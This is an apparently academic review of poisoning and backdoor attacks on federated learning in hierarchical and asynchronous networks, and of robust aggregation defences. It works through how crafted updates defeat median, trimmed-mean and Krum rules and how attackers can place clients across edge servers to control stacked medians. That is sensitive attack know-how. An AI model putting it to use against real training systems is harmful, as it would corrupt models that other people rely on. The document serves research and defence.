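# Poisoning attacks on federated learning in hierarchical and asynchronous networks, and the defences against them

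## Federated learning, its network designs and its attackers

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the devices or organisations holding them. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends back an update, which may be a gradient, a change in the model's parameters, or the whole retrained model. A server combines the updates into the next version of the shared model, and the cycle repeats. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 poisoning attacks and 17 defences, Google has used federated learning to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, Apple to personalise Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank to rate the credit of small businesses.

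The server cannot see the clients' data or training, so it has to take each update largely on trust. In a poisoning attack, a single dishonest client can exploit that trust to degrade the shared model, or to plant a fault in it that only the attacker knows how to trigger. Researchers developed most of the known attacks and defences for a simple network, in which one server waits for all its clients and then compares their updates. In many real networks, updates pass through intermediate servers, arrive late, or both.

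### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. It runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, w(t). Each chosen client k runs several passes of gradient descent over its own nₖ training examples and returns the resulting model, wₖ(t+1). The server then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

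w(t+1) = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ(t+1)

Here n is the total number of examples across the clients in the sum. Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples would get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

If every client takes one gradient step on all its data, the averaging formula reproduces ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. Letting clients take many steps between averages reduces communication, which is the scarce resource when the clients are phones. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with synchronised gradient descent. The method works only because all clients in a round start from the same model. When the same researchers averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the resulting network performed badly. When the two networks started from the same parameters, their average performed better than either of them.

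### Edge servers between the clients and the cloud

A cloud server can reach millions of clients, but over slow and unpredictable connections. A computer at a mobile base station has quick links to its clients and few of them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning*, put the two together in an algorithm they named HierFAVG. Two numbers set its rhythm. After every κ₁ local steps, each edge server averages the models of its own clients and hands the result back to them. After every κ₂ of these edge aggregations, the cloud server averages the edge servers' models and sends the result to everybody. Both averages weight by data:

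edge server j: wⱼ = Σ (nᵢ / Nⱼ) · wᵢ, summed over its clients i

cloud server: w = Σ (Nⱼ / n) · wⱼ, summed over the edge servers j

where Nⱼ is the number of examples held by all the clients of edge server j. With κ₁ = 6 and κ₂ = 10, clients synchronise with their neighbours every 6 steps and with the rest of the network every 60. With κ₂ = 1 the scheme collapses back into FedAvg.

How well hierarchical training works depends on how the data are distributed. Liu and colleagues define client-edge divergence as how far a client's gradient can differ from that of its edge group, and edge-cloud divergence as how far a group's gradient can differ from the global one. Their bounds suggest that, for a fixed number of steps between cloud aggregations, frequent edge averaging (small κ₁, large κ₂) keeps the model closer to what centralised training would give. If every edge group already holds a representative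 sample of the whole population's data, the network can delay cloud aggregation with little harm to the model. The edge layer also changes how much influence a given number of dishonest clients has.

### When the server acts

FedAvg is synchronous, so the server waits for all the clients it selected, and the slowest client, called the straggler, determines how long each round takes. A common workaround is to invite about 30% more clients than needed and ignore the last to respond, but this wastes their work and biases the model towards people with fast devices. Adding clients does not help much either. Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues found in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2021) that going from 100 to 1,000 clients per round cut the number of rounds by less than half.

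An asynchronous server does not wait. It changes the global model as soon as any one update comes in. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, write the rule as

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t−τ)

where η is the server's learning rate, or step size, and g(t−τ) is a gradient that some client computed on an older version of the model. The number τ is the staleness of the update: how many versions of the global model have appeared since the one the client trained on. A stale gradient points downhill from a place the model has already left. The usual remedy is to give it less weight. In *FedAsync*, an early algorithm of this family, a mixing parameter controls how far each arriving model shifts the global one, and *Asynchronous Federated Optimization* (2019) reports that smaller values work better when staleness is large.

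The semi-asynchronous design lies between synchronous and asynchronous training. Nguyen and colleagues' version, FedBuff, lets clients come and go freely but collects their updates in a buffer, and the server updates the model only once the buffer holds K of them. They found K = 10 a good setting across their benchmarks. Setting K = 1 gives plain asynchronous training, as *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) points out. The buffer also allows secure aggregation, a cryptographic or hardware technique that lets the server see only the sum of several updates.

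Suppose client A needs two minutes to train, client B three and client C five. Suppose also that sending takes no time, and that the asynchronous and buffered servers give each client the current model as soon as it uploads. All three clients start from version 0.

| Minute | Who finishes | Synchronous | Semi-asynchronous (K = 2) | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | server waits | buffer holds A's update | version 1; A's staleness 0 |
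| 3 | B | server waits | version 1 from A and B; staleness 0 | version 2; B's staleness 1 |
| 4 | A again | A is still idle | buffer holds A's second update | version 3; A's staleness 1 |
| 5 | C | version 1 from A, B and C; staleness 0 | version 2 from A and C; staleness 1 for both | version 4; C's staleness 3 |

In five minutes, the synchronous server has made one new model, the buffered server two and the asynchronous server four. Client C did the same work in each case, but its staleness ranges from 0 to 3. The buffer lowers staleness because the server produces new versions less often. Nguyen and colleagues show that if the maximum staleness without a buffer is τ, a buffer of size K reduces it to at most τ/K, rounded up.

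*Optimizing Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Alahyane and Comte, 2025) showed that tuning a network only to minimise staleness slows it drastically, because far fewer updates get through. Some delay is therefore normal in a healthy asynchronous network, so a dishonest client can send late updates without standing out.

### What attackers want, control and know

An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack makes the model err only on inputs that carry a trigger the attacker chose, while it behaves well on everything else. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) give the example of an image classifier that labels some green cars as birds but labels all other cars correctly. They expect backdoors to be harder to detect because the defender seldom knows which inputs to check. Ordinary test accuracy is a poor measure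 of backdoors, so researchers also report the attack success rate, the share of triggered or targeted inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker corrupts. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data but leaves the training procedure unchanged. The simplest case is label flipping. In a digit-recognition task, for example, the attacker relabels every 0 as 9, every 1 as 8, and so on. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself. This gives the attacker much more freedom, because the update need not be one that any dataset could produce. In the crudest forms, the attacker sends random noise or the honest gradient with its sign reversed. Many backdoor attacks combine data and model poisoning. In model replacement, the attacker trains a backdoored model on poisoned data and then enlarges the resulting update,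 because averaging it with the honest updates would otherwise dilute it.

In most of the literature, the attacker controls some of the clients, either by taking over real devices or by registering fake ones. A client that may send anything, whether through malice or a fault, is called Byzantine. An attack's success depends a good deal on how many clients the attacker controls. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, which used handwritten digits from 3,383 people and no defence, backdoors became less and less effective as the share of compromised clients fell below 1%.

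Hierarchical and asynchronous networks give attackers more points to attack. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* that gateways and roadside or factory nodes are attractive targets because they combine the updates of many devices; an attacker who captures one can substitute their own model. An attacker on the network path can delay an update or replay an old one, and a dishonest client can choose when to upload. Encryption and digital signatures protect the channel, but they do not stop a malicious client with valid credentials.

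Attackers also differ in what they know. Sign reversal requires no knowledge beyond the attacker's own clients. Stronger attacks use the honest clients' updates, for instance their mean and spread, to craft harmful updates that still look ordinary. Researchers distinguish full knowledge, where the attacker can read every client's update, from partial knowledge, where it can read only those of its own clients and must estimate the rest. Full knowledge is rarely realistic when the data sit on thousands of private devices, but it gives an upper bound on the threat. Gao and colleagues therefore test their defence against an attacker who has full knowledge and also knows how the defence works.

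### The basic robust aggregation rules

Plain averaging offers no protection against these attacks. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single Byzantine client can make any weighted sum of updates equal any vector it chooses. Given what the others send, the client solves for the update that makes up the difference. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with one that limits how far a minority of clients can move the result.

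If four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 for a single parameter, their mean is 1.075. If a fifth client sends −20, the mean falls to −3.14, and the model moves a long way in the wrong direction.

For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median sorts the values the clients sent and takes the middle one. For example, the median of −20, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 is 1.0.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also sorts the values, then discards the largest and the smallest fraction β and averages the rest. With β = 1/5, it drops the poisoned value, −20, and an honest one, 1.4, and the average of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1 is about 0.97. The attacker gains nothing by sending −20 instead of 0.7, because either value would be the smallest and the choice between them doesn't change the result of either rule.

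Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both rules and showed that any rule has a minimum error. For a well-behaved (strongly convex) problem with m clients holding n examples each, where a fraction α of the clients are Byzantine, this minimum is of the order of α/√n + 1/√(nm). Recruiting more clients shrinks only the second term.

Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, works on whole updates. Given n updates of which at most f are Byzantine, it scores each one by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and keeps the update with the lowest score. For the five numbers above, with f = 1, each value is scored on its two nearest neighbours. Krum keeps 1.0, which has the lowest score, 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, while −20 scores more than 870. If the score covered all the other updates instead of only the nearest ones, two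 colluding clients could defeat it. One would send an extreme value to shift the mean of the whole set, and the other would send a value at the new mean. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n.

Norm clipping limits the size of each update without checking whether it agrees with the others. The server sets a bound M and, before averaging, shrinks any update longer than M to length M. With M = 2, the −20 becomes −2 and the average of the five is 0.46, so the model still moves in the right direction, but less than half as far as it would without the attack.

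Clipping targets enlarged updates, such as those used in model replacement. In Sun and colleagues' 2019 tests, where 90% of honest updates had norms below 2 in most rounds, a bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. But *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) describes a backdoor that succeeds under a tight bound, and with few chances to attack, by anticipating what other clients will send later. The paper concludes that clipping is still necessary against extreme updates but is not sufficient alone. Krum and the median stopped the 2022 attack, which was designed to evade only clipping.

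### How crafted updates got past the rules

When a majority of the values are honest, their median always lies within the range of the honest values, but it can still have the wrong sign. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest clients and two attackers. The honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and the poisoned ones are −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which came from an honest client but has the opposite sign to the honest mean, so the update increases the loss when it should reduce it.

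*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) presents a general method for exploiting this weakness. The attacker works out which way the global model would move in the current round, then looks for updates that push it as far in the opposite direction as the server's rule allows. Each push can be small because the effects add up over the rounds. With 20 of 100 clients compromised, the error rate of a neural network learning to read digits rose as follows:

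| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Crafted, partial knowledge | Crafted, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Median | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The damage was greatest for Krum, because it adopts a single update in full, so an attacker whose update is chosen determines the result of that round. Label flipping had little effect on Krum or the trimmed mean, which is why a defence tested only against data poisoning can look much better than it is. The theorems behind the rules still held, but they bound the error only up to a constant, and that constant was large enough to allow the damage.

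These results date from 2019 and come from small image datasets, but this type of attack remains effective. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, Fang and colleagues' attack was among the three most damaging model poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The other two were random noise and sign reversal, which are among the oldest attacks. On MNIST, a set of images of digits, subtler attacks that imitate the statistics of honest updates were the most effective.

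### What the rules take for granted

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum compare clients' updates with one another, so they need several updates at once. The original analyses also assume synchronous rounds in which every client computes its gradient on the same current model. In Blanchard and colleagues' scheme, a vector that fails to arrive in time counts as zero. All three rules also require a majority of honest clients, and Krum requires a slightly larger one.

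An asynchronous server handles one update at a time and has no others from the same moment to compare it with. A buffered server has several, but clients may have computed them on different versions of the model, so honest updates can differ just because of their age. Unlike defences that compare updates, norm clipping can handle them one by one. In a hierarchical network, the edge servers receive the individual updates and send only their averages to the cloud server. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from whichever server uses it, which protects privacy but prevents that server from comparing them.

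The original analyses of these rules also assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is false in nearly every federated network. McMahan and colleagues made non-IID data (data that are not "independent and identically distributed") a defining feature of the field, since what one person types or photographs does not represent the population. Experimenters usually imitate this by dividing the classes of a standard dataset unevenly among clients, often with a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameter α (unrelated to Yin and colleagues' α) sets the skew. At 0.1, a client may hold little beyond one or two classes, while large values give every client much the same mix.

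When clients' data are heterogeneous, honest gradients point in different directions, so a gradient's distance from the others is no longer evidence of malice. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) illustrate this in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* with clients that hold either −1 or +1. If six hold −1 and five hold +1, the true mean is close to 0, but the median and Krum both return −1, which doesn't reflect the five honest clients that hold +1.

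Karimireddy and colleagues trained models with 20 honest clients and no attackers, using a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others. When the clients' data were alike, every aggregation rule reached about 98% accuracy. When the data differed, plain averaging still reached 98.75%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%. These models had learnt only the two or three most common digits. An attacker can make this worse by copying an honest client's updates, and no filter can single out the copies because they are identical to the originals. In the researchers' "mimic" attack, on data with balanced classes, 5 of 25 clients copied one honest client. Accuracy dropped to 64% with the median and 37% with Krum, while plain averaging kept 93%.

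Later work has not removed the difficulty. In an October 2026 survey, Dang and colleagues still describe honest updates that look like outliers under severe skew, and filters that reject useful minority clients or admit malicious updates that resemble theirs. One rule, centred clipping, was almost unaffected in Karimireddy and colleagues' earlier tests. It limits how far each update may lie from a running estimate of the average. Dang and colleagues report from two later studies that it too can deteriorate substantially when poisoning and non-IID data occur together.

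Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is to shuffle the updates, average them in small random groups called buckets, and apply the robust rule to the averages. These averages differ less from one another than individual updates do, so fewer honest contributions look like outliers. But one Byzantine update contaminates its whole bucket, so with s updates per bucket, the Byzantine share of the rule's inputs can be up to s times as large.

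## How layers of aggregation change an attacker's influence

In a hierarchical network, a client's update passes through two averages before it reaches the global model. With the weights that HierFAVG uses, the two averages together dilute a poisoned update by exactly as much as a single average would.

### Two averages, one weight

Client i's weight at its edge server is its share of the group's data, nᵢ/Nⱼ, and the edge server's weight at the cloud server is the group's share of all the data, Nⱼ/n. The client's weight in the global model is the product of the two:

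(Nⱼ / n) · (nᵢ / Nⱼ) = nᵢ / n

This is also its weight in FedAvg without edge servers. A client with 100 of the 1,000 examples in its edge group, in a network with 10,000 examples, has a weight of one tenth of one tenth, or 1%. A third layer would add another fraction, and the terms would cancel in the same way, so the result holds at any depth. An attacker who uses model replacement has to scale up the poisoned update by a factor of 100 to offset the averaging, with or without an edge server.

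Blanchard and colleagues' proof also applies when every layer takes a weighted sum, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. A single Byzantine client can therefore still make the final aggregate equal any vector.

The cancellation depends on three conditions: the cloud server weights edge servers by their data, each edge server averages once before reporting, and each client reports to one edge server. Real networks often fail to meet at least one of them.

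### Where the equality breaks

If the cloud server gives all J edge servers equal weight, the client's weight becomes (1/J) · (nᵢ/Nⱼ). This shifts influence from clients of large edge servers to clients of small ones. For example, in a network of 1,000 clients with equal data, one edge server might serve ten clients and nine others 110 each. A client of the small server then has a weight of 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100, ten times its share in a flat network. An attacker who takes over all of the small server's ten clients controls 10% of the average with only 1% of the devices.

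The ordinary median, the trimmed mean and Krum give all edge models equal weight when the cloud server applies them, because these rules ignore how much data each model was trained on. This happens even if the designer never explicitly chose equal weights.

Equal weights limit how much influence a client can gain by overstating its dataset size. The server usually has to trust each client's reported nᵢ, so under data weighting, a client that claims an enormous dataset can push its weight towards 1. If all J edge servers count equally, the same lie only takes weight from other clients on the same edge server, and the client's share can never exceed 1/J.

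The second departure is that HierFAVG averages models at the edge κ₂ times between cloud aggregations. After the first edge average, the edge server sends its clients a model that contains the poison. Honest clients train from that model, so their next uploads carry the poison too.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Let p be the attacker's share of its edge group. In every edge round, the attacker shifts the edge model by p·δ in some harmful direction, and the group's training leaves a fraction r of whatever shift was there before. After G rounds the edge model has moved by

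p·δ · (1 + r + r² + … + r^(G−1))

With five equal clients in the group and δ = 1, one attacker shifts the edge model by 0.2 in a single round. After ten rounds, the shift is about 0.4 if r = 0.5 and 2.0 if r = 1. If the network has 20 such edge servers, averaging at the cloud divides these shifts by 20, to 0.02 and 0.1.

The value of r depends on the attack. Honest clients' training counteracts poison that raises the loss on ordinary data, because their gradients reduce that loss. It does much less to remove a backdoor, because honest clients hold few or no inputs with the trigger. By this reasoning, repeated edge rounds should help backdoors more than untargeted attacks.

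A flat network of the same 100 clients would reach the same 0.02 or 0.1 if it also ran ten rounds, because the attacker would contribute 0.01 in each. In this model, the edge layer gives the attacker no extra influence per training round. It fits more rounds between two cloud aggregations, so a hierarchical network is more exposed than a flat one after the same number of cloud rounds. It also concentrates the harm on the attacker's neighbours, whose shared model moves 20 times as far as the global one.

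The third departure occurs when a client is within range of two edge servers and both count it in full, which nearly doubles its weight. If two edge servers have ten equal clients each and share one of them, there are 19 clients in all. The shared client gets 1/20 of the weight through each server, or 10% in total, while each of the others gets 5%.

*Hybrid Hierarchical Federated Learning over 5G/NextG Wireless Networking* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) avoids the double counting by dividing a client's weight by the number of edge servers it reports to. It then weights each edge server by the sum of these shares. The shared client in the example gets a weight of 1/38 through each server and 1/19 in total, the same as every other client.

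Even with the weight corrected, updates still cross between groups. In Liu, Xue and colleagues' design, a client in an overlap averages the models it receives from its edge servers, trains from that average and uploads the result to all of them. This is meant to carry what one group has learnt into the next before the cloud server acts. With 15 of 57 clients in overlaps, and each edge server's data dominated by two of the ten classes, training converged up to twice as fast as in an ordinary hierarchy. The researchers did not study attacks, but a poisoned update can spread in the same way. A malicious client in an overlap reaches two groups directly, and even an honest one will pass on poison from one edge model to the other.

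### The cost of stacking medians

Averaging offers no protection at any depth. Replacing each average with a median is an obvious alternative, but medians protect much less well when they are applied in layers.

The usual measure is the breakdown point, which *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (Labo, 2024) defines as the smallest fraction of the inputs that can corrupt the result when their values go to infinity. For a mean of n values it is 1/n, since one bad value is enough. For a single median over all the clients it is about one half, and papers on federated learning commonly give it as 0.5, including *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025).

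For example, a network might have 9 edge servers with 11 clients each, 99 clients in all. Each edge server takes the median of its clients' values, and the cloud server takes the median of the 9 results.

1. To control the median of 11 values, the attacker needs 6 of them.
2. To control the median of 9 edge results, the attacker needs 5 of them.
3. The attacker therefore needs 5 × 6 = 30 clients, placed six to a group in five groups.

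An attacker would need 50 of the 99 clients, just over half, to control a single median over all of them. Stacking medians reduces this to 30 clients, or 30%. The attacker needs nobody in the other four groups, and the honest minority's votes in the five captured groups don't count towards the final result. A party can win an election in the same way, with narrow majorities in most districts and a minority of the votes overall.

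The pattern extends to any number of layers. If each aggregator at layer ℓ takes the median of b_ℓ inputs, the attacker needs ⌈b₁/2⌉ × ⌈b₂/2⌉ × … × ⌈b_L/2⌉ clients, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, out of b₁ × b₂ × … × b_L. Statisticians know the case of equal groups as the remedian, which Rousseeuw and Bassett studied in 1990 as a way to approximate the median of a long stream of numbers with little memory. Labo gives its breakdown point as (⌈b/2⌉/b)^k for k layers of groups of b. With wide groups this approaches 1/2^k: a half, a quarter, an eighth. With a fixed group size it goes to zero as layers accumulate. For groups of 11:

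| Layers of medians | Clients | Needed against a single median | Needed against stacked medians | Share of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 54.5% |
| 2 | 121 | 61 | 36 | 29.8% |
| 3 | 1,331 | 666 | 216 | 16.2% |
| 4 | 14,641 | 7,321 | 1,296 | 8.9% |

Overlapping coverage increases the attacker's influence, because a client that reports to two edge servers counts in both medians. Suppose the five targeted servers cover areas that overlap in a ring, and the attacker places three clients in each of the five overlaps. Each server then receives six malicious values, three from each of its two overlaps, so 15 malicious clients have the same influence as 30 that each report to one server. Liu, Xue and colleagues' correction does not help here, because an ordinary median has no weights to divide.

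A network can also use different rules at its two layers. For the same 9 groups of 11, the fewest attackers who can force the global value wherever they like are:

| Edge servers | Cloud server | Attackers needed, of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| average | average | 1 |
| average | median | 5 |
| median | average | 6 |
| median | median | 30 |
| pass every update on unchanged | median | 50 |

The second row resembles a well-known defence for flat networks. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) proposes that a single server sort the gradients it receives into batches, average each batch, and take the geometric median of the averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. As with Karimireddy and colleagues' buckets, one attacker corrupts the average of a whole batch. An edge layer that averages creates such batches even when this isn't intended,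 and with only nine edge servers, five attackers in different groups are enough to corrupt a majority of the averages.

These counts are what an attacker needs for complete control of the result. An attacker who falls short of them can still move the result within the range of honest values, and *Fall of Empires* showed that, for a single median, this can be enough to reverse the sign of a step.

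A median of medians can also give the wrong answer with no attacker present. Suppose 99 clients are split into nine groups of 11, and 69 clients honestly hold +1 while the other 30 hold −1. If five of the groups each contain six of the 30, those groups have a median of −1, so the median of medians is also −1. A single median over all 99 clients would be +1. In a network whose edge servers follow geography, clients with similar data often share an edge server.

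### Where the attackers sit

Thirty malicious clients are enough only if the attacker places them perfectly. In the same network, 69 could fail if 44 of them filled four groups and the other 25 were spread evenly, five to a group, across the remaining five. Each of those five groups would keep an honest majority, and so would the cloud server's median. If 30 malicious clients are placed at random among the 99 positions, the chance that they fall six to a group in five groups is about one in 8 billion.

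In a flat network that takes one median, an attacker gains nothing by moving clients from one place to another. In a hierarchical one, placement can decide whether the attack works. Consider 30 attackers among 10 edge servers with 10 clients each. They could put three clients in every group, fill three groups entirely, or put six in each of five groups. Plain averaging gives them 30% of the weight in all three cases. With medians, the outcome depends on the arrangement:

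| Placement | Average at edge, median at cloud | Median at edge, average at cloud | Median at both | One median over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in each of 10 groups | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| 10 in each of 3 groups | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| 6 in each of 5 groups | fails | fails | fails | holds |

"Fails" means that the attackers can force any value, and "holds" that the result stays within the honest range.

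Attackers who control five of the ten edge servers can manipulate the median, because the median of an even number of values is normally the mean of the middle two, and the attackers supply one of those. For the same reason, just 25 attackers would be enough, with five in each of five groups.

Attackers can still shift a median that holds. If three attackers in every group of ten send very low values, each group's median falls between the second and third lowest of its seven honest values. Every edge median drops in the same direction, so the cloud server has no unaffected median that would reveal the drop. If the attackers instead fill three groups completely, the cloud server's median falls between the second and third lowest of the seven honest edge medians. This second shift is smaller if the groups' data are alike, because edge medians then differ less than individual clients do, but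 it may not be if each region has its own kind of data.

Filling whole groups also helps the attacker avoid detection, because a captured group has no honest majority for a malicious update to stand out against. A filter at that group's edge server therefore cannot detect the attack by comparing clients with one another. Only the cloud server, or a check against some outside standard, can reveal it.

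The realistic placement depends on how the attacker gained control of the clients. Malware that infects one brand of device would spread roughly evenly over the groups, while an attacker who runs a factory or a campus would fill a few of them. For the six-in-five pattern, the attacker must know which client reports to which server and have some control over it. Attackers with fake or mobile clients might have both, since a device in a wireless network usually reports to a nearby station. A system could make this harder by assigning clients to groups at random, but it would lose the short, fast connections that are the main reason for having edge servers.

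### The Newcastle experiments of 2024

The arithmetic covers a single step of aggregation, but a neural network trains over many. In *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning*, Alqattan, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared federated networks of different depths over whole training runs, using the same attacks and data-weighted averaging at every level.

All the networks had 100 clients and one cloud server, which ran 20 rounds. The researchers count the clients as a level, so their flat network has two levels. The three-level network had 20 regional servers between the clients and the cloud, each serving five clients. The four-level network added four servers between the regional servers and the cloud, each serving five regional servers. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on pooled data. The tasks were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing)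 and CIFAR-10, with the training images divided unevenly among the clients.

The attackers controlled 1, 5 or 10 clients. They used three client-side attacks: random label flipping, reversal of the sign of the model's parameters, and a backdoor planted through targeted label flipping. In some runs, all the malicious clients sat in the overlap between two regional servers. (Other runs had malicious regional servers.)

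The untargeted attacks mostly did little harm. When ten clients flipped labels at random, the misclassification rate on MNIST rose by only 0.2%. Sign reversal also had small effects in the three-level and four-level networks, even when all the attackers were in an overlap, but it significantly harmed the flat network when ten clients reversed their signs.

Backdoor attacks, by contrast, hardly changed accuracy on clean images, and their success rate rose with the number of malicious clients. Among the federated networks, the success rate was highest with four levels, lower with three and lowest in the flat one. Placing the attackers in an overlap raised it further. Neural cleansing, a repair method that treats neurons a backdoor may have affected, reduced the success rate substantially in every design. It works on the finished global model, so it does not depend on how many layers the updates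 passed through.

Alqattan and colleagues attribute both patterns to the hierarchy. They argue that several levels of aggregation smooth out the outliers that untargeted attacks introduce, while the structure of the four-level network changes the probability of selecting malicious clients, which favours backdoors. Alqattan's doctoral thesis, *Security of Distributed and Federated Deep Learning Systems* (2025), adds that the layers let malicious updates propagate more effectively before they reach the global model.

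The smoothing explanation conflicts with how the models are weighted. If 100 equally weighted clients have about the same parameters, w, and ten of them reverse the sign before sending, the average is 0.9w − 0.1w = 0.8w. The result is the same if regional servers average the models first.

The networks differed in how often their clients trained, as well as in depth. Each regional server averaged twice for every report it sent upward, and in the four-level network each server above it averaged three times per report. Over the 20 cloud rounds, clients trained 20 times in the flat network, 40 times in the three-level network, and 120 times in the four-level network. Malicious clients in the four-level network therefore had six times as many opportunities to train the backdoor into the model as those in the flat network.

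Extra training could explain both the mild effect of untargeted attacks in the deeper networks and the rise in backdoor success. In the simplified model of repeated rounds, when honest training counteracts the poison, the poison's effect soon reaches a limit while honest learning continues, so longer training favours the defender. When honest training does not counteract the poison, its effect keeps accumulating, to the attacker's advantage.

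The models that learnt most from the clean examples also seem to have learnt most from the poisoned ones. Without any attack, clean accuracy was highest with four levels, intermediate with three and lowest in the flat network, the same order as backdoor success. The thesis attributes this accuracy pattern partly to the additional aggregation rounds. The pooled model is stronger evidence, because it had no layers but still had consistently high clean accuracy and was notably vulnerable to the backdoor. If depth itself made backdoors succeed, pooled training should have been the safest design.

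Alqattan comes close to this view in her thesis, writing that more frequent aggregation speeds up convergence but also amplifies targeted attacks. The experiments cannot separate the effect of depth from that of the number of training rounds, because the two rose together. A fair test would give all the networks the same number of client training rounds, for example by running the flat one for 120 rounds. The current results show that these four-level networks were easier to backdoor, but not whether the fourth level was the reason.

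Overlapping coverage can give malicious clients extra weight and let them poison two regional models at once. In the training algorithm that Alqattan sets out, each regional server draws on all the clients in its coverage area and weights them by their data, with no reduction for clients that belong to two areas. If 10 of 100 clients with equal data are malicious, and only those 10 are counted by both servers, they hold 20 of 110 shares, or 18% of the weight instead of 10%. Dividing the weights, as Liu, Xue and colleagues do, would remove the extra weight, but the malicious clients could still poison both models.

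### How depth hides the attackers

Even if layers add nothing to a client's weight, they affect what a server can detect. In *Analysis of deep learning under adversarial attacks in hierarchical federated learning*, Alqattan, Snasel and colleagues (2025) examined whether the models that edge servers produce can be used to distinguish honest edge servers from those that are malicious or have malicious clients. They found that a four-level network copes well when the attackers are concentrated in certain regions, but struggles when they are dispersed.

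The researchers compared edge models in pairs, using a score that combines four measures: the angle between the two models, the distance between them, their correlation, and their divergence when treated as distributions. They scaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and took the root mean square. They argue that a single measure is too easy to satisfy, because an attacker can craft an update that looks harmless by one measure but abnormal by another.

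Alqattan's thesis describes the experiments more fully. They again used 100 clients and 20 edge servers, divided into four regions of five servers each. The data were split extremely unevenly among clients, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01, so each client saw only a few classes. Half of the edge servers were malicious or had malicious clients. In the regional attack, these ten servers filled two regions. In the distributed attack, the four regions contained five, three, two and zero of these servers.

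After the first round, an algorithm sorted the edge servers into two clusters according to their scores. The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are, with 1 as the best possible value. Across the three datasets and four types of attack, it came out as follows:

| Network | No attack | Regional attack | Distributed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 0.36–0.55 | 0.77–0.93 | 0.73–0.94 |
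| Four levels | 0.57–0.60 | 0.72–0.93 | 0.56–0.74 |

The malicious servers formed a distinct cluster wherever they were with three levels, but only when they filled whole regions with four. Under the distributed attack, the separation was hardly better than with no attack, and some malicious servers from the mixed regions fell in the same cluster as honest ones.

Repeated averaging within a region is a likely reason for this. In the four-level network, edge servers in the same region share a regional model several times before the cloud server acts. If a region contains both honest and malicious servers, the honest ones train from a regional model that already contains the poison, so their models come to resemble those of the malicious servers. The three-level network has no regional models. The scores without an attack are consistent with this explanation. With four levels, edge servers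 in the same region were more alike than servers in different regions, while with three levels there was almost no such difference.

A high silhouette score shows that there are two groups but does not identify the malicious one, and group size does not help when half of the servers are malicious. Many defences assume that honest models resemble one another more than malicious ones do, but this assumption often failed in these experiments. Under random label flipping, edge models in fully malicious regions were more alike than those in honest regions. In the distributed attack on the four-level network, this was true for every attack type. The average difference between edge models was also lower during attacks than without them, because the malicious updates pulled the models in a common direction. A cloud server that treated similarity between models as evidence of a healthy network would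 therefore have rated the poisoned network above the clean one.

These attackers were simple. They never changed their behaviour during training, did not coordinate to avoid detection and, unlike Fang and colleagues' attackers, did not craft their updates to look ordinary. But half of the nodes were malicious, far more than most attackers could control. With fewer malicious nodes, the honest servers would at least form the larger cluster, but each mixed region would also contain less poisoning to detect.

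## Filtering at the edge and weighting at the cloud

Several defences for hierarchical networks give the two layers different tasks. The edge servers filter out suspicious clients, and the cloud server then gives less weight to suspicious edge models or excludes them. This only works if the edge servers are honest and can read individual updates.

### What each layer can detect

An edge server receives every client's update separately, so it can reject one client and keep the others. But it may serve only five or ten clients, which is too few to show what is normal across the network. The cloud server receives models from every region, but each model combines the updates of multiple clients. If it gives a region less weight because of one malicious client, the honest clients there lose influence too.

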